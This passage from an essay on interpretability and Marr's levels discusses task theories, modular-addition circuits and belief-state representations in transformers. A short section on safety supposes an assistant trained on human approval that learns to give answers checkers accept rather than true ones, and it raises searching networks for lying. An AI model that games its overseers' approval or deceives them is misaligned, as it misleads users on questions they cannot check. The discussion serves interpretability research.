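choose *a* to maximise benefit(*a*) − cost(*a*).

Ku and colleagues mention an application to language models, which can write out reasoning before they answer. Suppose that a model gets 60 per cent of questions right with no reasoning, 75 per cent after one paragraph, 82 after two and 85 after three, and that each paragraph uses resources worth four percentage points of accuracy. The best policy is to stop after two paragraphs, because the third would add only three points. Someone who considered only accuracy would see stopping there as a mistake.

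This still leaves room to ask why a procedure is appropriate. But it makes the levels much less independent, because a theorist has to know something about the machinery before specifying the resources each procedure uses. It also assumes that the system arrives at the best available procedure. Training may instead produce one that is good enough and easy to reach. Predicting that procedure would require a theory of learning as well as a theory of the task.

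Facts about a network can also constrain the theory of its task. Vilas and colleagues note that a type of network may be mathematically incapable of solving a certain problem, in which case any account that credits it with the solution must be wrong. They argue that findings at each level should limit what researchers accept at the others. This is a reasonable way to work, but it differs from Marr's approach more than it seems to, since he gave priority to the theory of the task.

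### Discoveries that came from looking first

Pillow lists several discoveries in neuroscience that no theory of a task had anticipated. Two of them, grid cells and hippocampal replay, came from recording brain activity. A grid cell becomes active when an animal passes through any of a set of places that form a regular triangular pattern. In hippocampal replay, cells that were active in sequence during a journey become active in sequence again while the animal rests.

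*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Goncalves and Welchman trained to judge depth. By tracing the strength and sign of its connections, they found, somewhat surprisingly, that it relied mainly on suppressing wrong matches.

Marr held that understanding a system requires a theory of its task, and that research should begin with that theory. These cases count more against the second claim than the first. Goncalves and Welchman began elsewhere, but they explained why the strategy works by appealing to a fact about the task, the fact that a feature that fails to match is evidence against a depth. So researchers may discover a mechanism before they have the theory of the task that explains it.

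Starting from the parts has also had disappointing results. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that biologists have mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, but the map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. Vilas and colleagues cite a critic who said that projects to map the human brain had "overpromised and underdelivered".

It is also doubtful that anyone can study a network without a theory, since a researcher has to choose which parts to examine, which inputs to try and which behaviours to record. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate features. The tool assumes that only a few features are active at a time and, like the linear mappings in swap tests,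 that each one corresponds to a direction in activation space. Its results can still seem free of theory because researchers don't have to specify which concepts to find. Stating the assumptions at least lets researchers test them.

### Explanations fitted after the fact

In Kipling's *Just So Stories* the leopard gets its spots for a reason that is pleasing and invented. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, accuse their colleagues of something similar. Their targets are theories on which people's judgments are close to the best possible inferences from uncertain evidence. Such theories have parts that a theorist can adjust. For two competing possibilities, Bayes's rule is

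final odds = strength of the evidence × initial odds.

A theorist who can choose a person's initial odds after hearing their judgment can present almost any single judgment as optimal. Suppose the clouds favour rain by four to one, and someone looks up and judges rain and no rain equally likely. That judgment is ideal if they started with odds of one to four for rain, perhaps because they live in a dry place. If they had answered eight to one, initial odds of two to one would have made that answer ideal.

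Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a related criticism in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), calling such models "significantly unconstrained" because the modellers ignored evidence about mental processes and seldom measured the environment they were making assumptions about. In their reply to commentators, *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), they favoured keeping the approach in a form that combines rational analysis with mechanism. *Post hoc rationalism in science*, a commentary on their article, extends the criticism to any theory that declares people's judgments optimal after the data have been collected.

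Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, answering Bowers and Davis, say that they use optimal solutions to explain behaviour and rarely set out to show that people are optimal. They also say that a single experiment can refute a particular model but not a general framework. Their best point is about measurement, and I expect most critics would grant it.

Common words are easier to recognise than rare ones, and ease of recognition varies with the logarithm of a word's frequency. Several rival models include a logarithm simply because it fits the data. A Bayesian model by Dennis Norris instead sets the initial probability of each word from counts of how often it occurs, and the logarithmic relationship follows from that. Because the words are counted in advance, there is much less freedom to choose assumptions that fit the results.

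For neural networks, this reply works best when the researchers generated the training data themselves, because they know the initial odds exactly. It is weaker for a large language model, where a theorist who explains a prediction by saying that such text is common may be guessing about training data they have never seen.

Interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra also raised the just-so problem in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), which criticizes studying only the finished network and ignoring how it developed. A trained network may contain leftovers that, like the human tailbone, once served a purpose but no longer do. Language models, for example, often have similar representations for words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. The model may be grouping words by grammar, but the similarity could also arise just because the words often appear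 together, as in "football match". Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more credible because some models learn short-range patterns first during training, and learn longer-range ones more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

Saphra's remedy also applies to theories of optimal behaviour, though she was not criticising them. Researchers can save copies of a network throughout training and check whether the structure that a task account predicts appears when performance improves. If it appears much earlier or later, the account is probably missing something.

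### Same answers in training, different answers elsewhere

Training minimises an average penalty over the inputs in the training data:

average penalty = Σ *p*(*x*) × penalty(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is how often input *x* occurs. An input that never occurs has *p*(*x*) = 0 and drops out of the sum, so the objective places no direct constraint on what the network does with it. Two networks can both reach the ideal solution on the training data and give opposite answers everywhere else.

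Vilas and colleagues point out that a network that separates pictures of animals from pictures of objects may have formed a general representation of animals, or it may rely on backgrounds that happen to accompany animals in the training pictures. Saphra and her co-authors found such differences when they trained text classifiers on the same task repeatedly from different random starting points. The classifiers fell into distinct groups that differed in how well they handled new kinds of input. The worse group might simply have needed more training, so the researchers checked earlier copies of the networks. Some networks did move to the better group, but others became more firmly settled where they were. The task alone cannot explain why these networks differ.

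This matters most for safety. Suppose developers reward an assistant for answers that human checkers accept, and the checkers never make a mistake on the training questions. A model that gives true answers will get the same score as a model that gives whatever the checkers would accept. Their answers will differ on questions too hard for people to check, which may be the ones where people most need a truthful assistant. We can't tell from the objective which of the two models training will produce.

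A task account can still help by showing where the two would differ, and so which inputs to test. But when nobody can check the answers, testing behaviour is not enough, and researchers need evidence from inside the network. Even then, they need to know what to look for. He and colleagues give deception as an example. Before searching for the parts responsible, they would ask what counts as lying for an AI system, what function a lie serves in the model's wider behaviour, and how the model might represent both the truth and an intention to mislead.

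### Where researchers stand

Vilas et al., He et al. and Ku et al. all want interpretability research to cover all of Marr's levels. He et al. observe that most work concerns implementation, with some on algorithms, and call the computational level "relatively underexplored". Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, warn of a confusion in such proposals. Hamrick and Mohamed, for instance, put the learning algorithm at Marr's algorithmic level, but the learning algorithm describes how people produced the network and doesn't specify what procedure the trained network runs.

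In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording conclude that, for now, people best understand a network through its objective, architecture and learning rule. They note that fewer than a hundred lines of code, which students can understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and they doubt that anyone can compress these into something a person could grasp. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short list that does the same for Go. Much knowledge of the world is just as hard to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones, and these facts don't follow from any principle.

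Lillicrap and Kording, like Marr, look for understanding somewhere other than the weights, but a recipe for training a network does not explain why any particular answer is right. Their argument is also a problem for theories of the task, because a task that is easy to state can have a solution that is too complex to summarize. "Predict the next word" is a short instruction, but its ideal solution contains a vast number of facts, including all the facts about balloons. A short theory of the task is possible only when the data have a short description, as in the small artificial problems that researchers often study, or when the theory covers only a particular regularity within a larger task. Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility that someone will find a compact account of trained networks.

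Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of trained networks, are more hopeful. Some compare their work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that performs well on new inputs must have picked up regularities, and that regularity makes a short description possible. They want explanations whose intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer, as well as its outputs. They exclude explanations by purpose, such as "the heart is there to pump blood", from their definition of the field, although they do not regard other kinds of interpretability as useless. They admit that the project depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms such networks learn, which Lillicrap and Kording doubt.

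Interpretability research has many critics, including some who work in the field. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and more than twenty others describe its unsolved problems, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the field needs help clarifying its concepts. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that he and his colleagues are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal, though he also thinks the number of successes is rising fast. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues describe growing concern that much of the work has had no practical effect. They propose judging the work by whether it helps people make concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

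In July 2026 Keller and Eisenmann judged that the methods were still far from making language models understandable and typically explained only a narrow range of abilities, prompts or neurons. One project they review used GPT-4 to describe what each neuron in the older model GPT-2 responds to. The descriptions matched the behaviour of more than a thousand neurons well but failed for the vast majority. None of this shows that task theories would do better, and they would have to pass the same practical tests.

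### Questions to put to each case

General arguments do not settle how useful a theory of the task is, since the answer plainly varies from one task to another. It is more informative to take particular networks and ask:

1. *What did the task account predict before anyone looked?* Nobody can have fitted a prediction to results that did not yet exist. It also matters how easily the prediction could have failed. Vilas and colleagues suggest asking how likely a method would be to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. Swap tests with flexible mappings, which untrained networks could pass, do badly by this standard.
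2. *Could a circuit account have predicted it?* Someone who has traced a circuit in one network may be able to foresee what that network will do with a new input, but have no grounds for expecting the same structure in a network of a different design. If the circuit would have led to the same prediction just as easily, the theory of the task has added little.
3. *Where did the network depart from the account?* It may make errors that the ideal solution would not, behave unexpectedly on inputs outside the training data, or contain parts that the task gives no reason to expect. A theorist can often absorb such a departure by adding a cost or a limit to the task. That is a real explanation if someone has measured the limit independently, and a just-so story if its only support is the departure itself.

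## Modular addition in small networks

The shop that adds prices on a twelve-hour clock is doing *modular addition*, which means adding two whole numbers *a* and *b*, dividing by a fixed number *p* (the *modulus*), and keeping the remainder. If *a* and *b* each range from 0 to *p* − 1, there are only *p*² possible questions, each with an undisputed answer, so the ideal solution is completely known. How a network will compute those answers is much less obvious, because it receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 8 comes after 7.

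### Why waves suit remainders

Suppose that a network places the numbers 0 to *p* − 1 around a circle, giving each number *x* the coordinates

(cos(2π*kx*/*p*), sin(2π*kx*/*p*)).

With *k* = 1 the numbers go round the circle once, as on a clock face, and with *k* = 5 they go round five times. As *x* increases, each coordinate rises and falls in a wave, and *k* is the wave's *frequency*.

Adding *s* to any number turns its point through the same angle, 2π*ks*/*p*. If we write the point as a complex number, the turn is a multiplication, so adding *s* multiplies the wave by a constant. Apart from rescaled copies, these waves are the only functions on the clock with this property. Taking the remainder doesn't move the point, because subtracting *p* rotates it by a whole number of full turns.

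To choose an answer, the network can give each candidate *c* the score

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

where the sum runs over the frequencies it uses. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. For 7 + 8 on the twelve-hour clock, frequency 1 alone gives the right answer, 3, a score of 1 and its neighbours 2 and 4 a score of 0.87. The gap is only about 0.13. Frequency 5 places neighbours far apart, so adding it helps a great deal:

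| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The runners-up are now 1 and 5, and the gap is 1. Training tends to produce wide gaps, because the network converts scores into probabilities and training penalises any probability below 1 for the right answer.

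### How researchers found the waves

Anyone who knew this mathematics could have predicted the waves, but researchers found them by looking. They were interested in the task because of *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer with a modulus of 113. (A transformer, the design behind language models, has an *attention* step that mixes information from different positions in the input before ordinary units process it.) The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and began to get the others right after about 10,000 passes through the data. Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed a surprising periodicity inside such a network, and Neel Nanda then worked out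 an algorithm from the weights:

1. Look up the sine and cosine of each number at a few frequencies.
2. Combine them into the sine and cosine of the sum, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. Compare the result with every candidate answer, which produces the score given above.

The network relied on five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its scores. Ablation gave stronger evidence of this. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly increased the average penalty, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions in activation space that carry the five sines and cosines, the penalty rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

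The fit was looser for individual units. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a single-frequency formula.

As Saphra recommends, Nanda and colleagues also examined the network throughout training. The wave circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. Performance jumped afterwards, as *weight decay*, a standard penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers that had been masking the circuit's effect. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never made this jump. The task explains why a wave circuit works on new pairs, but not why the jump was delayed or why the memorised answers disappeared.

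### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called Nanda's algorithm the *clock* and asked whether similar networks always learn it. The clock has to multiply sines by cosines, which attention makes easy, so they compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to weight its inputs equally. Both networks learned to add modulo 59 and arranged the numbers in circles, but the one with fixed attention seemed to use the circles differently.

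The network took the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. On the twelve-hour clock, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°, so their midpoint is in the direction of 225°. Doubling that gives 450°, or 90°, which is the position of 3. The numbers 11 and 4 also add up to 3. Their midpoint is on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side, at 45°, and doubling that also gives 90°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line, so the network only needs to work out which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint (hence the name *pizza*). This requires absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily, but no multiplication.

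The method has a weakness. The midpoint of 7 and 8 is 0.97 of the way from the centre to the rim, but the midpoint of 11 and 4 is only 0.26 of the way. For opposite numbers it is exactly at the centre, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 look identical although the answers are 8 and 10. The pizza score is the clock score with an extra factor for this distance:

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

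Unlike a clock network, a pizza network should therefore be less confident for some differences between *a* and *b*. Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting everything except one circle from the representation of the numbers. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Accuracy fell to 33 per cent overall, and to zero at particular differences. With three circles it recovered to 91 per cent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The standard transformer scored 100 per cent with three circles, and the difference between the numbers did not affect its accuracy.

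*The Clock and the Pizza* then varied the strength of attention gradually from none to normal. The networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to do so. The task and the ideal solution were the same throughout, so nobody could have predicted from them which algorithm a network would learn. The architecture mattered, as Pillow argued.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly passed a strict test for circular representations, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left the explanation of these arrangements to future work.

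### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single strategy, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders on dividing a number by 3 and by 4 determine its remainder on division by 12. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, the sum of 7 and 8 leaves remainders of 0 and 3, and the only hour with both remainders is 3. A wave of frequency 4 repeats every three hours on this clock, and a wave of frequency 3 repeats every four, so the two waves together can be used to check both remainders.

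This began as a prediction from number theory that was only partly right. When the modulus had factors, the networks did prefer frequencies that divided it, but they often learned just one of these, along with others that matched no factor. McCracken and colleagues therefore relaxed the theorem. A wave that doesn't fit the modulus exactly still picks out an *approximate coset*, a set of numbers that lie a few equal steps apart around the clock. Several such sets together narrow down the answer.

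They prove that if every unit in the first layer follows a wave of one frequency, each is active only on an approximate coset. This adds little to the observation that the units follow waves, since they acknowledge that any wave would satisfy their definition. A second theorem is more informative. It concerns how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from all the wrong ones:

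*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where *n* is the modulus, *m* the number of frequencies, ρ the chance of success and δ the required gap per frequency. With a modulus of 113, four frequencies give a gap of more than 0.1 per frequency at least half the time. With a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. In trained networks, too, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

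Networks with a single hidden layer and no trained step for representing the numbers are an exception, because they use every frequency. Adding either a layer or such a step reduces the frequencies to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. They place the strategy they describe at Marr's computational level. I would put it at the algorithmic level, because it is a way of finding the remainder and doesn't explain why the remainder is the thing to compute.

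In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, much of the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) went further and said that the clock does not arise in practice. They examined what the hidden units receive after the attention step in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had published. If the clock network had already added the angles by then, the points should form a ring. In both networks, the points filled a disc, as midpoints do. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, although statistical tests could still distinguish the two designs. A theorem rules out the ring if each unit receives one wave for *a* plus one for *b*, and the starting points of the two waves follow the same distribution.

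If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Nanda's second step is wrong in detail, but the evidence for the five frequencies and the final scores still holds. Specialists with complete access to a one-layer network still disagree about how it adds. Their dispute is partly about how different two procedures must be to count as two algorithms, since the differences that Zhong's team measured in the networks' outputs are real.

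### Why training prefers waves

A network could get every answer right without using waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) use the *margin* to explain why trained networks use them anyway. The margin is the right answer's score minus the best wrong answer's score, on the question where that difference is smallest, for weights of a fixed overall size. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the margin of the best possible weights approaches the largest margin possible. Morwani and colleagues prove that in their networks, the largest margin requires each unit to use a single frequency and the network as a whole to use every frequency.

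A unit contributes more to the average margin if it specialises in one frequency. Its contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the unit's weights for *a*, for *b* and for the answer. Only matching frequencies multiply together, because the task is addition. If a unit that uses a single frequency contributes 1, a unit that splits its weights evenly between two contributes only 0.71, because the split divides each strength by √2 and so reduces each of the two products to 0.35.

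Using every frequency at equal strength also gives all the wrong answers the same score. With a modulus of 113, which has 56 frequencies, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5.

The theorem assumes a prime modulus, one hidden layer of at least 4(*p* − 1) units that square their input, an unusual measure of the size of the weights, and training on every possible pair. It describes the best weights but doesn't prove that training finds them. In experiments, networks of this kind approached the predicted margin, and networks with more ordinary units and penalties came close to one frequency per unit. But Nanda's transformer used only 5 of 56 frequencies, so the theorem can't fully explain that network.

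In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues at Yale University (2026) describe how frequencies compete within each unit during training. Each unit starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest, with its input and output waves best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others until only it remains. Which frequency wins depends on the random start, so a large population of units covers every frequency. In their main experiments, with a modulus of 23 and 512 units, all 11 frequencies appeared.

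The units' outputs are then combined in a kind of majority vote, which is slightly flawed. Squaring the sum of two waves also produces a term for each number separately, so twice 7 and twice 8 (2 and 4 on the clock) also score above the rest, by half as much as the right answer does. Nobody would predict these false peaks from the task. The proofs assume squaring units and small initial weights, and the main results concern training on all pairs, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalise to. The article treats grokking separately, as memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation.

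Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, predict the order in which a network learns its frequencies. When the initial weights are very small, the training penalty falls in steps. During each plateau, the inactive units slowly align with a useful wave until one grows large enough to reduce the penalty. Squaring networks that learn modular addition acquire the frequencies in decreasing order of the size of their coefficients. These predictions come from a simplified two-step process that stands in for real training. Kunin and colleagues prove that the two agree for one very simple type of network, but a general proof is still missing.

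### Other groups, and what the theory contributed

Modular addition is a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element has an element that undoes it. The ways of shuffling a list also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one and then the other. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. The *irreducible* representations are those that don't break down into smaller ones, and for modular addition they are the waves.

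Networks that learn other groups should therefore use irreducible representations, even on tasks that nobody has inspected yet. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's algorithm to other groups by replacing rotations with matrices. Morwani and colleagues proved the corresponding margin result for some groups, including the shuffles of up to five objects. The Yale team's *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about training, that for any finite group each unit almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, where there is one). The proof again assumes squaring units and training on the complete table of answers, and it replaces training in small steps with an idealised continuous process. The paper's fuller account of how the units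 jointly produce the right answer covers only groups in which order makes no difference, as in addition.

However, a unit can use the predicted features even if the network doesn't use the predicted algorithm. McCracken and colleagues report that Dashiell Stander and others trained networks on shuffles under the same conditions as *A Toy Model of Universality*, but instead of the matrix algorithm they found circuits that sort shuffles into cosets (blocks of related shuffles).

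I think group theory gave researchers the vocabulary and an explanation of why waves are the right features for addition. It did not lead anyone to the waves in Nanda's network, and researchers could not use it to determine whether a network uses the clock or the pizza, or matrices or cosets. They learned those facts by inspecting networks, and some of them are still in dispute.

For multiplication, the theory did guide the inspection. Earlier researchers had looked at networks that multiply two numbers and keep the remainder, and found every frequency present, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of waves. With a prime modulus, the nonzero numbers also form a clock under multiplication, but in a different order. For a modulus of 7, the successive powers of 3 leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then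 return to 1. Multiplying 2 by 6, which are 3² and 3³, means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 12. With waves drawn around this reordered clock, the representation of the numbers needed only a few frequencies, and the units fell into clean groups by frequency. The earlier researchers could see every weight, but they had analysed the weights using the waves for addition.

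## Networks that predict a hidden process

Every modular addition problem has one right answer, but in most sequences the past leaves the next item uncertain, so the best a predictor can do is give the correct probability of each possible next item. When a known random process produces the sequence, researchers can calculate these probabilities and work out what a predictor must keep track of to give them. They can therefore draw what they expect to see before they examine the network.

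### Two coins and a listener

Suppose someone out of sight repeatedly tosses one of two coins and calls out the results. Coin A lands heads 80 per cent of the time and coin B 20 per cent. After each toss there is a 30 per cent chance that the tosser swaps coins. This is a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unseen state (here, the coin in use) changes at random with probabilities that depend only on the present state, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities.

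A listener who knows all these odds can keep a running probability that coin A is in use. It starts at 0.5. If the first toss is heads, the listener revises it in two steps:

1. *Weigh the evidence.* Coin A accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the possibilities and coin B for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability that the coin was A is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.
2. *Allow for a swap.* The next coin is A if it was A and stayed, or was B and changed: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

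The listener should now expect heads with probability 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2, or about 0.57. If the second toss is tails, the joint probability of that result and coin A is 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.124, and for coin B it is 0.38 × 0.8 = 0.304. The probability that the tossed coin was A is therefore 0.29, which becomes 0.42 for the next toss after allowing for a swap. This is below one half, even after one head and one tail, because the more recent toss is better evidence about the coin now in use.

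For any hidden Markov model, the rule is

*b*′(*j*) = Σᵢ *b*(*i*) P(*x*, *j* | *i*) / P(*x*).

Here *b*(*i*) is the old probability of state *i*, and P(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the chance that a process in state *i* produces the symbol *x* and moves to state *j*. Dividing by P(*x*), the overall chance of the symbol, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The list of probabilities is the *belief state*. It contains everything from the past that helps predict future tosses. The earlier tosses matter only for what they reveal about the coin, because a listener who knew which coin was in use would get no further help from them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state without mentioning hidden states, as any summary of the history that predicts the whole future as well as the full history does.

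### A shape calculated in advance

The listener's probability for coin A can take only certain values. Whatever the earlier results, it lies between 0.57 and 0.65 after a head and between 0.35 and 0.43 after a tail. The toss before that splits each band in two. After a head, for example, the probability is between 0.57 and 0.60 if the previous toss was a tail, and between 0.64 and 0.65 if it was a head. Each earlier toss splits the bands again, without end. The possible values therefore form a fractal, a set that repeats its structure at smaller and smaller scales, and this structure follows from the odds alone.

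With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used a three-state process called Mess3. At each step, the process stays in its current state 90 per cent of the time and moves to each of the others 5 per cent of the time. It then produces a symbol, which 85 per cent of the time is the one matched to the state it is now in. The possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. The method for calculating them comes from computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

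Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol. It had four layers and a *residual stream* of 64 activations at each position, which every layer reads and adds to. The network was given only the symbols, not the states. The researchers then calculated the correct belief for every possible input of up to ten symbols and fitted a linear probe from the 64 final activations to the three probabilities. When they plotted the probe's output, it formed the predicted fractal.

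A probe can sometimes produce the expected shape even when the network doesn't represent it, so the researchers ran controls. A probe fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fractal collapsed to a blob at the centre of the triangle. In copies of the network saved during training, the shape emerged gradually and became more accurate as the predictions improved.

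The Mess3 result is less surprising than the picture suggests, because in this process the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief about the hidden state. Any network that predicts well must therefore contain that belief in some form by the time it produces an output. The only open question was whether a linear probe could read it.

The stronger evidence comes from a process in which different beliefs can give the same odds for the next symbol. A simple example repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. Someone who joins partway through and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random digit is next. Someone who sees 1 then 0 doesn't know whether the 0 was the random digit, so that the next digit must be 0, or the fixed one, so that it must be 1. Both observers should give 0 and 1 equal odds for the next digit, but they should have different expectations for the digits after it. A network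 that didn't keep track of this difference could still predict the next digit equally well, but it would predict later digits less accurately.

Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that repeatedly produces two random bits and then their XOR. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the process's hidden state, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the beliefs themselves (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They matched the distances between the next-symbol odds much less closely (*R*² = 0.31). The activations therefore carried more information than the network needed to predict the next symbol.

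This structure appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers, since no single layer contained it. The theory implies that the information should be somewhere in the network, but not where it should be or that it should be represented linearly. The researchers cite a hand-wired transformer that solves the XOR process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly, so the linear representation in trained networks is a discovery about training.

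### What a summary of the past must contain

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, reach a similar prediction from statistics. An *embedding* here is the list of activations from which the network makes its next prediction. If the network predicts perfectly, its embedding *s* must satisfy

P(next item | whole sequence) = P(next item | *s*),

which makes *s* a *predictive sufficient statistic*. What this could be depends on the process that generated the data. For numbers drawn independently from one bell curve, the count, average and spread of the numbers so far are enough. For a hidden Markov model, the belief state is enough. If the data come from one of a fixed list of possible sources, the probability of each source is enough.

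Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on all three kinds of data and fitted simple probes. On data with four hidden states and 64 symbols, the probe recovered the belief about the next state with 91 per cent accuracy. From the same embedding, it recovered the state in the most likely sequence, as found by a standard algorithm, with only 60 per cent accuracy. In another test the data were points scattered inside one of 784 rectangles. After 50 points, the probe identified the right rectangle more than 99 per cent of the time, or 88 per cent when the rectangles' sizes were less regular. After ten numbers from a bell curve, a probe could recover the tenth number but not the first nine, so the embeddings had not simply stored their input.

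This theory has a gap, because a network could satisfy the equation by representing only the odds of the next item, which are enough to predict it. The argument from later predictions closes the gap for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and can use only what they have carried forward. A transformer can look back at all the earlier items. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, and treat it as a hypothesis that their experiments support. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proposes training transformers to also predict their own next activations, so that they learn belief states.

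The theory also does not cover inputs unlike those in training. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that analysing the ideal learner gives no prediction about sequences held out of training, and bases its prediction on the architecture instead. Zhang and colleagues found that their probes still worked when the numbers came from a bell curve with a different centre, but the equation did not guarantee this.

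### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

All these results come from reading activations, and a network may contain information that it never uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the network that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3 uses the information in its activations. They changed the activations so that the probe would read a different belief, then checked whether the network's odds for the next symbol changed as Bayes's rule requires.

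With the ordinary kind of probe, which the 2024 study had also used, the output barely moved. A probe with a penalty on large weights read the beliefs less accurately but found a plane in activation space that worked:

| How the plane was found | Error in reading beliefs | Error after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.0001 | 0.21 |
| Probe with penalty | 0.004 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.003 | 0.0019 |

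Distributed alignment search, which looks for a mapping by trying swaps, is the standard of comparison here. It found a plane almost at right angles to the ordinary probe's plane.

The reason lies in how a probe sets its weights. If we describe the activations by directions that vary independently of one another, the weight on each direction is

covariance with the target / (variance + penalty).

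Suppose the network stores the belief along a direction with variance 5 and covariance 0.5 with the belief. Without a penalty, the probe gives this direction a weight of 0.1. Another direction has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 with the belief, but its weight is 10, a hundred times as large. A penalty of 0.1 cuts the second weight to 0.01 and leaves the first almost unchanged. The ordinary probe had put its weight on low-variance directions like the second, which can help it read the belief even though the network hardly uses them.

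So the network does use its beliefs, but not along the plane the original method would have identified. Emneby and colleagues made their edits at the last step before the output, so their results show that the output depends on the belief, but not how the network arrived at that belief. They also did not test the XOR process, where different beliefs can give the same next-symbol odds. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the proposed states must pass causal tests and also predict how the network moves from one state to the next on new sequences. It uses an untrained transformer for comparison.

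### How attention approximates the update

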